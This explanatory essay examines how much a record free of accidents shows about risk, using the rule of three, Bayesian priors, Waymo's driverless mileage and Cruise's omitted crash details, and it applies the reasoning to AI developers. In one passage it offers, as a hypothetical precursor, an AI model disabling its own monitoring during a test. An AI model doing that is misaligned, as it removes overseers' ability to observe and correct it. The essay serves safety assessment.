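# What a clean safety record shows when the worst case has never happened

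## What a run without accidents can and cannot show

A clean record is a period of operation with no recorded harm of a stated kind. An airline that has never had a fatal crash has one, as does a surgeon who has never lost a patient in a certain operation. An AI developer may have one too, if the harm is a catastrophe caused by one of its systems. People often offer such records as grounds for trust. How much trust they support is an old question in statistics, now called the zero-numerator problem because the observed rate of harm is a fraction with zero on top. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) points out that a rate of zero in the data indicates a low probability but does not imply a probability of zero.

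Some people treat an accident-free record as proof that there is no risk. In June 2013 the Canadian broadcaster CBC aired a dispute about the safety of a gas pipeline's joints. A proponent called their safety "absolute" because the site had no reported failure in its history, and an opponent replied that the risk might be very small but could never be zero. Breitung and Maes (2015) began *Estimating Event Probabilities using Zero Failure Data* with that exchange and asked how small the risk was. The answer depends partly on exposure, meaning the number of occasions on which the harm could have occurred, such as flights, reactor-years, or runs of an AI model. A small worked example shows why exposure alone is not enough.

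### Two developers with the same record

Imagine two AI developers. The careful one runs systems with a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe in any given year. For the careless one the chance is 2%. A regulator is looking at a company with five years of operation behind it and no catastrophe, and wants to know which of the two it is. (The figures are purely illustrative.)

Bayes' rule is the standard way to work this out. In its most convenient form it reads:

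posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The odds are the probability that the company is careful divided by the probability that it is careless. The prior odds are the regulator's odds before looking at the record, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the record is if the company is careful than if it is careless.

A careful developer has a 99.5% chance (0.999^5) of getting through five years without a catastrophe, and a careless one has a 90.4% chance (0.98^5). These figures assume that the years are independent, meaning that one year's outcome does not change the next year's chances, which is often doubtful in practice. The likelihood ratio is 99.5 divided by 90.4, or about 1.10. If the regulator started at even odds, it should now put the chance that the company is careful at 52%.

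Five clean years shift the odds very little, even though one developer is twenty times as dangerous as the other, because both would probably have had a clean record anyway. To get from even odds to 95% confidence on this evidence alone, the regulator would have to watch for about 154 years without a catastrophe. A catastrophe would shift the odds by a factor of twenty in the year it happened, but that evidence would come too late to prevent it.

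Now suppose the regulator looks at precursors, which are more frequent than accidents. A precursor is an event or condition that forms part of a known path to an accident. For an AI developer, it might be a model that disables its own monitoring during a test. Assume that each company has at most one precursor a year, with a yearly chance of 20% at the careful company and 80% at the careless one, and that the staff notice every one. The probability of five years without a precursor is then 0.8^5, about 33%, at the careful company and 0.2^5, about 0.03%, at the careless one. The likelihood ratio is 1,024, so a regulator who started with even odds would now put the probability that the company is careful at 99.9%.

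Most of that evidence disappears if the staff miss most precursors. If the detection rate (the share of relevant events that the people keeping the record would notice) is one in ten at both companies, the yearly chance of a *recorded* precursor drops to 2% at one and 8% at the other, and the likelihood ratio for five empty years drops to 1.37.

| What five years of records lack | Chance if careful | Chance if careless | Likelihood ratio | Even odds become |
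|---|---|---|---|---|
| A catastrophe | 99.5% | 90.4% | 1.10 | 52% |
| A precursor, with all of them noticed | 32.8% | 0.03% | 1,024 | 99.9% |
| A precursor, with one in ten noticed | 90.4% | 65.9% | 1.37 | 58% |

The last two records look identical. A regulator who sees five blank pages and doesn't know the detection rate can't tell whether the ratio is 1,024 or 1.37.

### When absence of evidence is evidence of absence

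The familiar slogan that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence is wrong if taken literally. The philosopher Elliott Sober (2009), in *Absence of Evidence and Evidence of Absence*, uses likelihoods, as above, so that an observation favours whichever hypothesis makes it more probable. If seeing an event would favour hypothesis A over hypothesis B, the event is more probable under A. Its failure to appear is then more probable under B, and so favours B. That second effect can be tiny, however, which is the charitable way to read the slogan.

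Sober describes an expedition that looks for fossils intermediate between two species to learn whether they share an ancestor. To use made-up numbers, suppose it has a 1% chance of finding an intermediate if they do and a 0.01% chance of finding something that passes for one if they don't. A find would favour common ancestry by 100 to 1, but finding nothing would favour separate ancestry by only 1.01 to 1, because fossils are so rare that the expedition would probably find nothing either way. Similarly, if catastrophes are rare even in a dangerous system, one catastrophe is strong evidence of danger, but a run without any is only weak evidence of safety.

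The likelihood ratio measures how strongly a clean record favors safety. It is the chance of that record if the danger is absent, divided by its chance if the danger is present. The numerator cannot exceed 1, so if a dangerous developer would get through the period cleanly 90.4% of the time, the ratio is at most 1 divided by 0.904, or about 1.11, even when the comparison is with a perfectly safe developer. A clean record is strong evidence of safety only if a real danger would very probably have caused an accident and someone would very probably have recorded it.

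What a clean record shows also depends on how accidents are recorded. Another of Sober's examples is a fishing net that brings up only fish above a certain length. Ordinarily this would favour the hypothesis that all the fish in the lake are that long over the hypothesis that half of them are. But if the mesh is too wide to hold shorter fish, the catch would look the same under both hypotheses and so favours neither. An accident record is similarly limited by what staff look for and write down and, for the very worst accidents, by whether anyone is left to keep a record.

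Sober also appeals to the principle of total evidence, which requires using the most detailed description of what one has observed. An expedition that found no intermediates may have found other fossils, and those may or may not support the same conclusion as the lack of intermediates alone. Similarly, "no catastrophe in five years" and "no catastrophe in five years, and two occasions on which an engineer happened to catch a dangerous fault the night before release" may both be true descriptions of a company's history. Those two occasions are near misses, events that caused little or no harm but could have caused serious harm had circumstances differed slightly. The longer description entails the shorter one and could easily favour the opposite conclusion, so anyone who has the longer description and reports only the shorter one is leaving out evidence.

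### The rates that a clean record rules out

A likelihood ratio requires two definite hypotheses, and a regulator often has no reason to pick 0.1% and 2%. Another approach is to find which rates the record excludes. The 95% upper bound is the highest event probability that a clean record does not rule out at 95% confidence.

To find it, let p be the chance of the event on each occasion and n the number of occasions. If the occasions are independent, the chance of no event at all is (1 − p)^n. The higher p is, the luckier a clean record would have to be. The bound is the value of p at which the luck required is exactly one in twenty:

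(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

By the rule of three, if none of n patients shows the event, one can be 95% confident that its chance is at most 3 in n. Hanley and Lippman-Hand set out this rule in a 1983 medical article, *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?*, and Cook (2010), in *Estimating the chances of something that hasn't happened yet*, shows where it comes from. Taking natural logarithms of both sides of (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives n × log(1 − p) = log(0.05), which is very nearly −3. For small p, log(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n.

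*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch et al., 1995) appeared during a boom in keyhole surgery, when surgeons were claiming zero mortality for their series of operations. Eypasch and colleagues collected published reports on removals of the appendix and gall bladder, none of which recorded a major blood vessel injury leading to death or the loss of a limb. Using the rule of three, they found that the reports were compatible with such an injury in up to 4 of every 1,000 operations for the largest series and up to 12 of every 100 for the smallest. They caution that the bound is higher for a small series because the series provides less information, not because its surgeons were more dangerous.

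After n years without a catastrophe, the upper 95% confidence limit on its yearly probability is roughly 3/n. This shortcut is recommended for n above 30, though even at n = 20 it gives 15%, close to the exact 14%. It is too inaccurate at n = 5, where it gives 60% and the exact formula, 1 − 0.05^(1/n), gives 45%. Five clean years therefore exclude only yearly probabilities above about 45%. A developer with a 40% chance of catastrophe every year would still get through five years about 8% of the time. Ruling out a yearly chance of 2% takes 149 clean years, and ruling out 0.1% takes nearly 3,000.

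Counting runs instead of years doesn't change the bound on next year's risk if use stays constant. Suppose a developer's models have run a billion times in five years without a catastrophe. The rule of three gives a bound of 3 in a billion per run, which is correct and sounds much better than the yearly figure. But at the same pace there will be another 200 million runs next year, so the bound allows up to 0.6 expected catastrophes and about a 45% chance of at least one, just as it does when calculated from years. If use rises tenfold next year, the same clean record allows up to six expected catastrophes, and the bound on the year's chance goes above 99%. The one real advantage of counting runs is that it shows this effect of growth.

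People often misread the 3 in the rule of three as the maximum number of events that a later run of the same size might bring. *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions* (Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen, 2009) corrects this mistake. The rule limits the average number of events, and actual counts vary around that average. If the average is 3, more than three events occur about 35% of the time.

The other misreading is to use the bound as a best guess, on the view that it is safer to err on the high side. Winkler and colleagues give a counterexample from their own experience. The newborn daughter of one of them was the first baby to test positive in an experimental screening programme for metabolic disorders, after some 13,000 correct negatives. Using the "conservative" false-positive rate of 3 in 13,000 in Bayes' rule gives a chance of just under 2% that she had the disorder. The rate they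 considered most reasonable, after consulting medical experts, gives over 5%, so the cautious rate made the disorder look less likely. They advise being candid about the whole range of uncertainty and leaving caution for the decision itself.

### Estimates from zero events

The observed frequency of accidents is zero, but zero is useless for planning as an estimate of the accident probability p. Any other estimate requires a prior, which is a distribution of belief over the possible values of p before seeing the data.

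Pierre-Simon Laplace's classic answer assumes that every probability of the event between 0 and 1 is equally likely at the start. It follows that after n clean trials, the chance of the event on the next trial is 1/(n + 2). Zabell's *The Rule of Succession* (1989) traces the history of this rule, including the example that made it notorious. Laplace counted 1,826,213 sunrises in five thousand years of recorded history and offered odds of 1,826,214 to 1 that the sun would rise again tomorrow. Later writers ridiculed him for this, but they tended to leave out his next sentence, which says that the number is incomparably greater for someone who understands the principle that governs days and seasons. The rule applies only to an observer who knows nothing beyond the record of past trials.

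After five clean years, Laplace's rule estimates the yearly risk at 1/7, or 14%. The other well-known default, the Jeffreys prior, puts more of its weight near 0 and near 1 and gives 0.5/(n + 1), or 8.3%. Quigley and Revie (2011), in *Estimating the Probability of Rare Events*, consider the usual methods unduly pessimistic and propose 1/(2.5n), or 8%. The regulator in the earlier example had a prior that gave equal chances to a yearly risk of 0.1% and one of 2%. The five clean years lower the regulator's expected risk from 1.05% to 1.00%.

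| Method | 5 clean trials | 100 clean trials | 1,000 clean trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed frequency | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The regulator's two-developer prior | 1.00% | 0.34% | 0.10% |
| Quigley and Revie, 1/(2.5n) | 8.0% | 0.40% | 0.04% |
| Jeffreys, 0.5/(n + 1) | 8.3% | 0.50% | 0.05% |
| Laplace, 1/(n + 2) | 14.3% | 0.98% | 0.10% |
| 95% upper bound (not an estimate) | 45% | 3.0% | 0.30% |

With five trials, the estimates above zero differ by a factor of fourteen. More data usually settles such differences, but here it does so only in absolute terms, because all the estimates shrink. The relative differences remain. Laplace's estimate is 1.7 times Jeffreys's after five trials, and the ratio rises towards 2 as the clean record grows.

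Both priors belong to the beta family, which has two parameters, a and b. After n clean trials the estimate is a/(a + b + n). Winkler and colleagues suggest thinking of such a prior as equivalent to having already seen a events in a + b trials. Laplace's rule thus starts from one imaginary event in two trials, and Jeffreys's from half an event in one. Each real clean trial adds 1 to the denominator but leaves the numerator unchanged, so the analyst's choice of a still affects the estimate however long the clean record gets.

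The same paper shows how a better-informed prior can change the estimate. Radiologists have long used a contrast agent that causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients. The first 167 patients given a new agent have no such reaction. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8% on the new agent's risk. That is twelve times the known risk of the old agent, but it is a poor reason to prefer the old one. Suppose instead that the radiologists expected the new agent to be about as risky as the old, with a 95% chance that its risk was below 0.75%. After the 167 patients, their estimate is 0.022%, with a 95% chance that the risk is below 0.11%. Almost all of the difference between the two upper bounds comes from what the radiologists already knew about contrast agents.

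Default priors do especially badly with catastrophes. Before any data, Laplace's rule gives the event a probability of one half, so a new AI company would have an even chance of causing a catastrophe in its first year, which is implausible. The results also depend on how time is divided into trials. *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) illustrates this with an imaginary region that has gone a decade without an earthquake. If the decade counts as one trial, the chance of another quiet decade is 2/3. If it counts as ten yearly trials, the chance is 11/21, or 52%, and it approaches one half as the trials get shorter. The answers differ because "every value is equally likely" means something different for a year than for a decade. Sevilla and Erdil recommend a formula that avoids this problem. After a clean period of length T, the chance of no event in a further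 period t is 1/(1 + t/T). For the developer with five clean years, the chance of a sixth is then 5/6. But they warn that the formula, like Laplace's, in effect assumes one event that never happened, so it gives poor guidance when there is good reason to think the event is rare and the observation period has been short, which is roughly the situation here.

The prior for contrast agents could be based on an older agent with a known rate. For pipelines, Breitung and Maes suggest a model in which all the sections of a network partly share their evidence, so that the estimate for a section with no incidents draws on sections that have had some. This works if some sections have had incidents. When no developer has ever had an AI catastrophe, pooling their records increases n but does not change a. A sensible prior for AI catastrophe then has to rest on other knowledge, such as how the systems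 work and what precursors have turned up.

### Small incidents and large ones

Developers do have small incidents, such as outages, leaks and harmful answers to users. These might provide evidence about the large incidents that haven't happened. In many fields the sizes of losses follow a regular pattern, and one can try to extend that pattern to losses larger than any yet seen.

The simplest pattern of this kind is the Pareto law:

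P(S > s) = (s_min/s)^a

Here S is the size of an incident, s_min is the smallest size the law covers, and the exponent a controls how quickly large incidents become rare. (This a is unrelated to the one in the beta prior.) Such losses are heavy-tailed, meaning that rare, very large events account for much of the expected total. With an exponent of 1.3, about one incident in 7,900 is more than 1,000 times the minimum size, but these incidents make up 13% of the expected loss. At an exponent of 1.0 or below, the formula gives an infinite expected loss, because ever larger and rarer events keep adding to it.

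Suppose a developer has had 20 incidents in five years, or four a year. If the exponent is 1.0, one incident in 1,000 exceeds 1,000 times the minimum, and the developer should expect about 0.004 of them a year. If the exponent is 1.3, it should expect about 0.0005. Both figures are far more useful than a bound of 45%, but they differ by a factor of eight, and 20 incidents are too few to determine which is right. *Power-law distributions in empirical data* (Clauset, Shalizi and Newman, 2007) gives the standard error of the fitted exponent, which in the notation used here is *a* divided by the square root of the number of incidents. For 20 incidents that is about 0.22*a*. If the best fit is 1.3, the standard error is 0.29, and an exponent of 1.0 is only about one standard error away. With about 75 incidents, the difference would be two standard errors.

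A record with no incidents provides no data for fitting a power law. The estimate of the tail exponent, which follows from the derivation in Newman's *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law*, is the number of incidents divided by the sum of the logarithms of their sizes relative to the minimum. For an empty record, this is zero divided by zero, which is undefined. A developer with no incidents therefore has less evidence about how large its worst accident could be than a developer with many minor ones.

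Even a long list of incidents helps only if the catastrophe belongs on the same curve. The standard error measures the uncertainty from having few incidents, assuming that the data follow the curve. It doesn't measure the uncertainty about whether the curve holds for larger incidents. Outages and leaks might well follow a single curve. But a catastrophe that came about in a new way, for example through a capability that earlier models lacked, would have its own causes and frequency, and no number of outages would help to estimate that frequency.

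### The hazard of a system and the conduct of an organisation

The example of the two developers conflated being careless with having a 2% yearly chance of catastrophe. A system's hazard is the chance that it will do the harm when the occasion arises. An organisation's conduct is what its people do, including how they test, whether they look for precursors, and whether they stop when they find one. A company can be careless with a system too weak to hurt anybody, or careful while working on a very dangerous one.

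A record without catastrophes is weak evidence about hazard. It is even weaker evidence about conduct, because conduct affects the record only through hazard. If half of all careless companies happen to have systems as safe as the careful company's, the likelihood ratio for five clean years falls from 1.10 to 1.05, and a 50% probability that a company is careful rises to only 51%.

The distinction between hazard and conduct also determines which evidence still applies after a change. Hazard is specific to a system and its use. When a developer replaces its model with a more capable one, the old model's record applies to the new one only to the extent that the two are alike in the relevant respects, and perhaps nobody knows which those are. Conduct is more likely to stay the same, since the same people and procedures are in place afterwards. It can still drift under commercial pressure or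 new management, but evidence about conduct is probably more useful for forecasts about systems that don't exist yet.

The ratio of 1,024 for precursors assumes that both companies notice them equally well, but noticing them is part of a company's conduct. Suppose the careful company notices every precursor, as before, and the careless one notices one in ten. The yearly chance of a recorded precursor is then 20% at the careful company and 8% at the careless one. The chance of five years with an empty log is 33% at the careful company and 66% at the careless one, which gives a likelihood ratio of 0.50. The empty log is now evidence of carelessness, and a regulator who started at even odds should put the chance that the company is careful at 33%. Logging a precursor in a given year, by contrast, multiplies the odds that the company is careful by 2.5.

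A clean log of precursors can be a good or a bad sign, depending on the detection rate. The log doesn't contain that rate, so somebody has to measure it separately, for example by planting known faults without telling the staff and counting how many they report.

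## Self-driving cars and the miles needed for proof

Self-driving cars meet the conditions for an informative safety record better than almost any other technology. Their exposure is the distance they drive, which their computers measure. One day's driving in a city is much like the next. Most crashes happen in public, where other people notice them, and the cars can be compared with human drivers on the same streets. If a clean record can prove that a new technology is safe, it should be able to prove that self-driving cars are.

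### Where 275 million miles comes from

In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the American research institute RAND asked how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show that they kill no more often than human drivers. In 2013, crashes on American roads killed 32,719 people over nearly 3 trillion miles of driving, a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

Their calculation treats every mile as an independent trial and runs the rule of three backwards, from a rate to a number of trials. A fleet with the human death rate should have only a 5% chance of a clean record over n miles:

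(1 − 0.0000000109)^n = 0.05

n = log(0.05) / log(1 − 0.0000000109) ≈ 2.996 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

In March 2018, after an Uber test car had killed a pedestrian, Smith (2018) sent a message titled *Autonomously Driven Car Kills Pedestrian* to a mailing list of safety engineers. He quoted RAND's estimate that a hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover the miles needed for proof.

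The test is also hard to pass. A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers has a 5% chance of driving 275 million miles without a death, and one twice as safe has a 22% chance. Even a fleet ten times as safe would fail about one time in four. If a single death occurs, the distance needed for the same conclusion rises to about 435 million miles.

Less severe harms are more frequent, so testing for them takes fewer miles. RAND put reported injuries in 2013 at 77 per 100 million miles. Fewer than 4 million injury-free miles would be enough evidence that self-driving cars' injury rate is no higher.

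### What Waymo's mileage can settle

Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project, runs driverless taxis. In September 2026 it reported that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. That is almost exactly the distance RAND called for. The cars have been in plenty of crashes, so the record isn't clean, but those crashes make it more informative about the common kinds.

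| Severity of crash | Waymo's crashes | Expected from human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |

The counts follow from the reductions that Waymo publishes. The intervals here are calculated from those counts with the exact Poisson method, treating the human rate as known. This simplification has little effect on the intervals because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the smaller fleet. Waymo's own calculations show that the interval's width hardly changes once the human benchmark covers more than 100 million miles.

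Most of the work in such a comparison is building the benchmark for human drivers. Waymo takes its own crashes from the reports that operators must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), including crashes that were someone else's fault. For human drivers, it uses police-reported crashes of passenger vehicles in the same counties, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its taxis drive most. Human drivers don't report about a third of injury crashes to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to compensate. It doesn't correct the rates for airbag or serious-injury crashes in this way, which probably favours the human drivers a little. The benchmark also doesn't adjust for time of day, and none of the cities gets much snow.

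A crash rate also depends on whether it counts crashes or the vehicles involved in them. Suppose two cars each drive 100 miles and then collide. There has been one crash in 200 miles, but each car has crashed after 100. A company that counts its own vehicles' crashes has to compare them with the rate per vehicle. *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, by the Waymo employees Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, lists RAND's study among those that used the wrong unit, because deaths per mile is not the rate at which vehicles are involved in fatal crashes.

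Three of the five areas had no serious-injury crashes, and Waymo lists a 100% reduction for each. These clean records provide very different amounts of evidence about safety.

| Area | Miles driven (millions) | Serious crashes expected at the human rate | Chance of none at the human rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 10.1 | about 1 in 20,000 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 3.6 | 3% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 1.9 | 15% |

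A fleet of ordinary human drivers would have a reasonable chance of matching the Atlanta record by luck, but not the Los Angeles record.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, has independently analysed an earlier part of the record. Self-driving companies have had to report minor crashes that human drivers would not report, so Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, read the written account of each incident and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. Only 22% of the 736 crashes in their sample met this test, even with doubtful cases included. On that basis, Waymo's driverless cars had 64 crashes in about 50 million miles, a rate 68% (95% interval 60% to 75%) below that of human drivers in the same areas. They acknowledge that their judgements were subjective, but their method shares few assumptions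 with Waymo's and leads to a similar conclusion. They add that a lower crash rate than that of humans does not make a car "safe", since the human average includes drunk and distracted drivers.

Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for fatal crashes because, it says, it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result. A rough calculation supports this. Teoh and colleagues counted 4,895 human-driven vehicles in fatal crashes over some 222 billion miles in Waymo's areas, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would have been in about six fatal crashes over the distance Waymo had covered by June 2026. Waymo's most severe category contains three crashes, and anywhere from none to all three could have been fatal. Human drivers would have three or fewer fatal crashes over that distance about 15% of the time and two or fewer about 6% of the time, so only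 a count of one or zero would meet the usual 5% standard. Waymo has therefore driven almost far enough to settle the question, but the result depends on one or two crashes.

Self-driving cars have the best-measured exposure of any AI system, but while their safety record is conclusive for injuries and strong for serious injuries, it is inconclusive for deaths. Events rarer than a fatal crash, such as a fault that makes hundreds of cars fail on the same afternoon, are too rare for this kind of comparison to assess.

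### Adding what the assessor already knows

RAND's method leaves out anything learned before the first mile, such as how carefully the engineers tested the brakes. Bayesian methods can include that evidence, but they normally require a complete prior, which is a probability distribution over every possible failure rate. An assessor who picks a distribution for mathematical convenience adds assumptions that nobody believes.

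*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applies conservative Bayesian inference to this problem. The assessor begins by stating only the beliefs that the evidence supports. For a self-driving car, these might be that the engineers have, with probability θ, met their goal of a death rate no higher than some very low value ε, and that the rate cannot be below some tiny minimum, because a tyre can burst on any car. Infinitely many priors are consistent with these two beliefs. For each prior, Bayes' rule gives the confidence, after the test miles, that the death rate is below the required limit p. The assessor adopts the lowest of these values.

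Nobody has to check infinitely many priors one by one. Zhao and colleagues prove that the least favourable one puts all its weight on just two rates. When the record is clean, it is easy to see which two. The probability θ goes on ε itself, the highest rate that still meets the goal, because any lower rate would make a clean record more likely and so earn more credit from it. The remaining probability goes just above p, on a car that is barely unacceptable and therefore as likely as an unacceptable car can be to get through the test. This gives:

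posterior odds = θ/(1 − θ) × ((1 − ε)/(1 − p))^n

This is the same calculation the regulator made about the two developers, except that the two rates come from a worst case instead of a guess.

Suppose the limit p is the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and the engineering goal is one-hundredth of that. An assessor who starts out 50% confident that the car meets the goal (θ = 50%) needs about 273 million clean miles to reach 95% confidence that its rate is within the limit. This is nearly the same as RAND's figure, although the two kinds of confidence mean different things. With θ = 90% the requirement is 69 million miles, and with θ = 10% it is 476 million.

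Evidence from before the road test can therefore reduce the test driving needed by hundreds of millions of miles, if it justifies a high θ. Zhao and colleagues suggest looking at how often similar systems that passed similar checks turned out to be sound, and at how thoroughly the developer has verified the simpler safety subsystems, such as one that stops the car when something goes wrong. The method makes conservative assumptions about everything the assessor hasn't specified, but it uses θ as given, and a developer that supplies its own θ has an incentive to choose a high one.

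The minimum rate makes a difference only once someone has died. The least favourable prior can then set the good car's death rate at the minimum, where a death would have been almost impossible, so a single death counts very heavily against the hypothesis that the engineers met their goal. Without a minimum, the worst case would be a good car that never kills anyone, and one death would reduce the assessor's confidence to zero.

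### When one trial predicts the next

All of these calculations assume independence. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, examine what happens without it. They consider software that has to respond correctly each time a certain situation arises, such as the protection system of a nuclear power station. Engineers call each such occasion a demand. In their model, x is the chance of failure on any one demand, and λ is the chance that a failure is followed by another failure. The probability of n successes in a row is:

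(1 − x) × (1 − (1 − λ)x/(1 − x))^(n−1)

If λ equals x, a failure does not change the chance that the next demand fails, and the formula reduces to (1 − x)^n. If λ is 1, a failure is always followed by another failure and a success by another success, so the first demand determines all the rest. The second factor is then 1, and the probability of n successes is 1 − x for any n, so a million successes are no stronger evidence than one.

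Even partial dependence between failures makes a clean record weaker evidence. Software that fails on 1 demand in 10,000 has a 37% chance of getting through 10,000 demands without a failure if its failures are independent. If λ is 0.9, so that failures arrive in runs of ten on average, the chance rises to 90%, and the 10,000 demands provide roughly as much evidence as 1,000 independent ones. With full dependence, the chance is 99.99%.

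Salako and Zhao give two reasons why successes might cluster in this way even when the software is bad. The demands in the test might all be unusually easy, or the procedure for spotting failures might be broken. Either would produce a long run of apparent successes, and more testing under the same conditions would reveal nothing new.

An assessor usually can't be sure whether the trials are independent, and after enough successes even a small doubt about this can determine most of the result. In an example with made-up numbers, an assessor starts with a 60% chance that the system is good, failing once in 100,000 demands, and a 39% chance that it is bad, failing independently once in 1,000 demands. The remaining 1% is the chance that the system is equally bad but its outcomes are fully dependent. The middle column below gives the assessor's confidence that the system is good after a run of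 successes. The last column repeats the calculation for an assessor who divides the 60% equally between the good system and one that never fails.

| Successes in a row | Confidence, no fault-free system | Confidence, fault-free system possible |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 60% |
| 1,000 | 79.5% | 79.6% |
| 10,000 | 98.2% | 98.3% |
| 100,000 | 95.7% | 97.6% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.3% | 96.8% |

At first, the successes rule out the independent bad system, and the assessor's confidence rises. But even the good system would be expected to fail about ten times in a million demands, so a million successes in a row would be very surprising if the system were good. The fully dependent bad system would usually produce such a record, so the assessor ends up believing that something is wrong with the test.

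A fault-free system would never fail, however long the test went on, so its share of the probability does not shrink. In the example, confidence still falls slightly after its peak, but it no longer collapses, because that share keeps it at or above 96.8% (30/31).

In Salako and Zhao's own method, the assessor provides a full prior for the failure rate but only limited information about dependence, such as a 5% chance that failures tend to follow failures. The method then assigns that 5% to the systems that lower confidence most, which are somewhat worse than the limit and have λ equal to 1. In their examples, which use a limit of 1 failure in 10,000 demands, conservative confidence at first stays close to ordinary confidence, then peaks and falls towards zero. They prove that it must eventually fall towards zero whenever the assessor gives any probability to positive dependence. The proof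 assumes a smooth prior, which leaves no chance that the failure rate is exactly zero. They report preliminary results in which allowing for that chance brings the conservative and ordinary answers much closer together.

The falling curve, however, shows the lowest confidence consistent with the assessor's stated beliefs at each point. The least favourable prior changes with the length of the test, so no single person's opinion need follow the curve. The curve is more a reason to check the test procedure than a forecast of what a sensible assessor will think after a million successes.

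Full dependence doesn't hold for ordinary car crashes. Waymo's fleet has had 183 injury crashes and went back to driving normally after each one. There is no such reassurance for rarer failures, because cars that run the same software share its faults, and a fault that only appears in heavy snow would not have shown up in 271 million miles of mild weather. The assessor also can't rely on the car being fault-free. As Zhao and colleagues point out, engineers cannot yet prove that driving software based on machine learning is correct, although they may be able to do so for a simple safety subsystem.

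AI developers face a similar problem. A billion runs of one language model on similar requests are far from a billion independent trials. If the model is dangerous only in a situation that none of those requests created, the number of runs hardly matters.

### Software updates and the miles already driven

Self-driving software changes often, so even a long safety record comes mostly from versions no longer on the road. Waymo pools the miles from all its releases. It argues that recent miles dominate the total because its fleet has grown so quickly, that splitting the record would leave each part with too little statistical power, and that researchers have long pooled data this way when studying technologies such as automatic braking. These are reasonable arguments for using the pooled record to measure how Waymo's cars have affected road safety so far. Whether next month's release is safe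 is a separate question, which Waymo says it addresses with its own pre-release testing and a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough to deploy.

Scanlon and colleagues acknowledge that a pooled, all-time total does not necessarily describe the version now in use, and that it becomes less sensitive to changes as it grows. Counting only the current version would solve that problem, but a version may be replaced before it has driven enough miles to judge it, and nobody has settled how large a change makes a new version. They also discuss counting only recent miles, in a rolling window, or counting all miles but giving more weight to the latest.

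The amount of driving needed to show that a new software version is safe depends on the harm being measured. Waymo's cars drive millions of miles a week. At five million miles a week, about a day without an injury crash could be enough to show that a new release causes fewer of them than human drivers do. For serious injuries, it would take about three weeks without one. For deaths, it would take more than a year by RAND's standard. The developer would almost certainly have changed the software again by then, so the evidence on deaths, the harm people most want to rule out, would be out of date before it was complete.

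Miles driven by the old version can still count as evidence if there is reason to think the new version is no worse. Zhao and colleagues extend their method to this case by having the assessor state beliefs about the old and new failure rates together. If the assessor is 95% sure that the old version met the limit and 90% sure that the new one is at least as safe, then in the worst case the 5% and 10% doubts add up, and confidence in the new version is 85%. More miles on the old version could raise the 95% towards 100%, but raising the worst-case confidence in the new version above 90% would require evidence about the update itself.

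A series of good versions is also evidence about the developer's conduct, and that evidence applies to the next version better than the miles driven do. Teoh and colleagues note that a study of Google's early self-driving cars found a crash rate 64% below that of human drivers, that a later study of Waymo found one 55% below, and that their own figure is 68%. The software changed a great deal over those years and the service area grew, but the advantage over human drivers stayed about the same. This evidence only covers failures common enough to have appeared in the earlier studies, however. A developer that reliably catches faults that cause minor collisions might still miss one that causes a disaster.

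### The Cruise crash and who keeps the record

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi struck her and stopped, then tried to pull over while she was trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. Teoh and colleagues note that the dragging probably injured her further. Cruise reported the collision to NHTSA but left out the dragging. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits later that month, and in November 2024 the company admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report.

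The crash was recorded on time and under the right heading, so a low detection rate was not the problem. The report left out the software's decision to pull over, which reflected worst on the car because another driver had caused the first impact. The omission would not have affected a count of crashes, but it would have misled anyone using the report to judge how the software behaves after a collision. If a company will leave out such details, their absence from its reports is only weak evidence that its cars are safe.

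Self-driving companies control much of the data needed to judge their safety. Scanlon and colleagues point out that NHTSA's rules require companies to report crashes but not mileage, and only Waymo has published enough of both for a rigorous comparison. Teoh and colleagues identified 41 crashes of Cruise's driverless cars that a reasonable person might have reported to the police, but they lacked adequate mileage figures to calculate a rate. Nearly all the crash accounts they read had passages blacked out, and some were blacked out entirely. Their study of Waymo used independent methods but still relied on the company's own crash reports and mileage counts.

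Teoh and colleagues assumed that no fatal crash had gone unreported, because the press would have noticed. That assumption seems safe, but the details of a non-fatal crash are much easier to omit. Waymo reduces this problem for its most severe category by obtaining police reports. If it can't get a report in time, it has to mark the crash as "unknown", so the count of three may rise.

Insurance claims provide another check, because the people who file them are usually the ones who suffered the loss. Waymo describes a study with the reinsurer Swiss Re that covered about 25 million miles and found 92% fewer bodily injury claims than for human drivers. Waymo took part, but it could not have kept an injured pedestrian from filing a claim.

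## The Space Shuttle's twenty-four flights before Challenger

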